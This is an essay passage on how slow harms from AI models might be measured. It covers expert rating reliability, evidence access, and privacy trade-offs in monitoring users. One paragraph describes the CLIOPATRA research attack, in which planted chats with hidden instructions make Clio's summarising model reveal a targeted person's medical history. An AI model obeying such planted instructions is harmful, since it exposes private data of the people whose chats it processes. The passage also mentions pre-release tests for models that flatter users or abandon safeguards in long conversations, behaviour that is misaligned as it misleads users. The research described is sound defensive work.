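Even with good data, somebody has to judge how serious the risk is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists practise with a scoring guide together for 90 minutes, then score 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages. The researchers measured reliability, which is 1 if all the variation in scores comes from differences between the replies and 0 if none of it does. Reliability was 0.16 for the likelihood of harm and 0.19 for its severity, far below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed more on replies about suicide than on those about attention-deficit disorder.

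These figures probably overstate the disagreement. Reliability falls when the replies are similar in quality, and scores typically differed from the group's average by only about half a point on a five-point scale. But small differences matter in a risk matrix that multiplies likelihood by severity. If one assessor scores both at 3 and another scores both at 4, the results are 9 and 16.

The psychiatrists' scores for likelihood and severity were also highly correlated (0.91). They seem to have based both scores on one overall impression of danger. If so, multiplying the scores exaggerates differences between replies without adding information.

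In interviews, one psychiatrist reported looking first for direct harm, another at whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third at whether the reply suited the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training wouldn't remove such differences, and recommend preserving them instead of averaging them. A provider could therefore report a score as a range, such as "9 to 16", and decide in advance which end would trigger action.

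Assessors agree more when they have something concrete to check. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that two assessors who rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3 gave the same score 60% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. They disagreed mostly about practices that were described in documents but had no separate evidence, such as an automated check, to inspect. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight raters answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated its severity band from the answers. Two raters' answers produced the same band 92% of the time.

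*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes something similar for AI risks in general. It lists 64 observable factors, such as the sensitivity of the data and the frequency of past incidents, and suggests raising a rating by one level for each factor that applies. Murphy and Matthews haven't yet tested whether this makes assessors agree. For slow harms, agreement could be misleading, because two assessors can agree that an assistant has memory without knowing how much memory adds to the risk.

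Slow harms may be especially hard to rank. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts rated the vulnerability of groups such as users and developers to each of 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus when 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus in 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The risk of over-reliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more striking, or care about effects that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

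### Who can see the evidence

The provider of a consumer assistant has the conversations, the stored notes and the date of every model update, but it usually doesn't know whether a user still visits her doctor. A developer that licenses its model to a start-up may learn little about how people use it unless the start-up passes that information on. A hospital can test whether its clinicians have become worse at finding tumours, but it may not know what changed in the software. Regulators mostly receive documents and incident reports. According to Rao and colleagues, privacy law and promises to business customers can also stop companies from sharing their logs.

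Outside researchers usually have to rely on published statistics, users who donate their chats, or an invitation from the company. OpenAI regularly publishes figures, called Signals, on how people adopt and use ChatGPT across regions and age groups. These figures help governments plan training, for example, but don't measure whether someone is worse off after a year.

Anthropic went further in spring 2026, when it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage. It believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Teams at Stanford and Oxford each got results from about 250,000 Claude conversations, and the evaluator METR got results from about 250,000 coding sessions. Anthropic chose METR's sample from the weeks around a model release so METR could compare usage before and after. The company left out business customers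 and reviewed every result before sharing it.

The teams used a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, which reports only broad patterns and, according to Anthropic, never analyses any one person's behaviour. A team could learn, for example, that 2% of conversations concern family quarrels, but not whether one person had 30 of them. The pilot shows that outsiders can study usage data without reading people's chats, but it doesn't give them a way to study slow harm to individuals.

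### The surveillance objection

To detect a slow change in how a person uses a system, someone has to keep their old conversations, or information derived from them, for comparison with the new ones. For the office manager, that would mean keeping a year of remarks about her migraines, her colleague and her sister. The provider would also have to examine the histories of many people who are fine. If 0.07% of users show signs of a problem, it must analyse about 1,400 histories for each such user it finds.

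The analysis could also be used against a user. A provider that can tell when she is becoming dependent can work out which replies made her dependent, and could use them to keep her subscribed. This could happen without ill intent, since a product team might notice that the "at risk" group renews more often and start testing features on it. Users who know about the monitoring may also stop mentioning the things it is meant to detect, such as suicidal thoughts.

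As defenders of monitoring can point out, an assistant with memory already stores much of this information. But checking those notes for signs of harm can also create new information, such as the label "increasingly dependent", which is more damaging if it leaks than a note about a preferred recipe. Companies and researchers can limit this danger in several ways, but each makes slow harms harder to find.

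The simplest approach is to ask users for consent. For the companion chatbot study by Nguyen and colleagues, 167 of 303 surveyed users agreed to donate their conversations, and 130 of those 167 provided more than fragments. People who agree may differ from those who refuse. If the true rate of harm were 0.15%, but harmed users were half as likely to take part, a study would find a rate of about 0.075%. Users also can't consent on behalf of other people, such as the office manager's sister, who appears throughout the conversation history but hasn't agreed to its use.

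Deleting conversations quickly limits what a leak could expose, but a provider that deletes everything after 30 days can't see a change that takes eight months. It could instead keep one number a month for each user, such as how often they asked the assistant to settle a family dispute, and delete the text. Those numbers would show a rise, but if researchers later found a better warning sign, the provider couldn't count it in the deleted conversations.

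A detector could also run on the user's phone and show the result only to her. Nguyen and colleagues ran open models on their own systems to avoid sending the donated chats to an AI company, although running one on a phone would be harder. If the provider wants statistics, each phone can add noise before it reports. For example, the phone can toss a virtual coin, report the detector's actual result on heads, and toss again on tails to choose between "yes" and "no". The provider can't tell whether a particular "yes" is real, but it can estimate the overall rate of dependence signs because it knows how many random answers to expect.

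With this protection, measuring rare harms requires far more people. Detecting the rise from 0.10% to 0.15% would take about 47 million people in each group instead of 78,000. A company with 900 million users could manage that, but a start-up with a companion app could not. The protection also weakens if the phone reports every month, since twelve noisy answers reveal more about a person than a single answer does.

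Aggregate statistics need fewer people but can leak personal details. Clio removes these details from a short description of each chat, groups similar descriptions, discards small groups and has a model summarise the rest. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of the system, using invented medical chats mixed with real conversations on other subjects. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and plants fake chats that Clio is likely to group with that person's. Hidden instructions in the fake chats then tell the model to include the person's details in its summary. The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and its high-confidence answers were almost always right.

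The attack succeeded less often as the system processed more chats, and Annamalai and colleagues never tried it on Anthropic's live system. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Auditors of its spring pilot couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an outside researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who knows a study's design and plants chats in it. An attacker might need to plant millions of chats to get enough of them into the sample, which would make an attack harder but not impossible.

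Controlled access could preserve more of the detail needed to measure slow harms. Approved researchers would work inside the provider's systems, follow volunteers over time, and take out only results that a second team had checked. Anthropic already has parts of this arrangement. It may combine people's research interview answers with privacy-preserving summaries of their Claude usage, and compare answers from repeat participants over time. To prevent misuse, the provider would also have to bar its product teams from the linked data, and an outside auditor would have to check that it did. This is probably the best compromise for research, but it helps only future users. The study would also need a rule, agreed with each volunteer beforehand, about whether anyone may contact them if a researcher notices that they are getting worse.

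### Which harms can be caught, and when

Providers can catch a harm before release if it shows in the system's replies. They can load a model with a year of invented notes and measure whether it flatters users more, stops following its safeguards in long conversations, or repeats a user's mistake as fact. They can run these tests thousands of times without using anyone's private history. The tests would miss a cause of harm that nobody had thought to simulate.

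Other harms appear only in use, because they depend on real people or institutions. A provider can detect a modest fall in users' average satisfaction with their friends by giving a feature to randomly chosen users and surveying a few thousand volunteers. A hospital can test its clinicians without the software to find out whether they are losing skill, and a lender can check its tool's rejections by approving a few of those applicants at random. None of these methods requires monitoring everyone's conversations.

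Neither kind of test is currently likely to catch a serious harm that affects few people, takes months and leaves no trace in the chat. The same is true of a harm spread across several companies' products, since no single provider sees enough of it. Part of the obstacle is a lack of will. For about $3 million, a provider could pay 156,000 volunteers $20 each to answer questions at the start and end of a six-month trial. That might reveal that a memory feature leads a few more people in every 10,000 to lose touch with their families, but it still wouldn't show whether the office manager was one of them.
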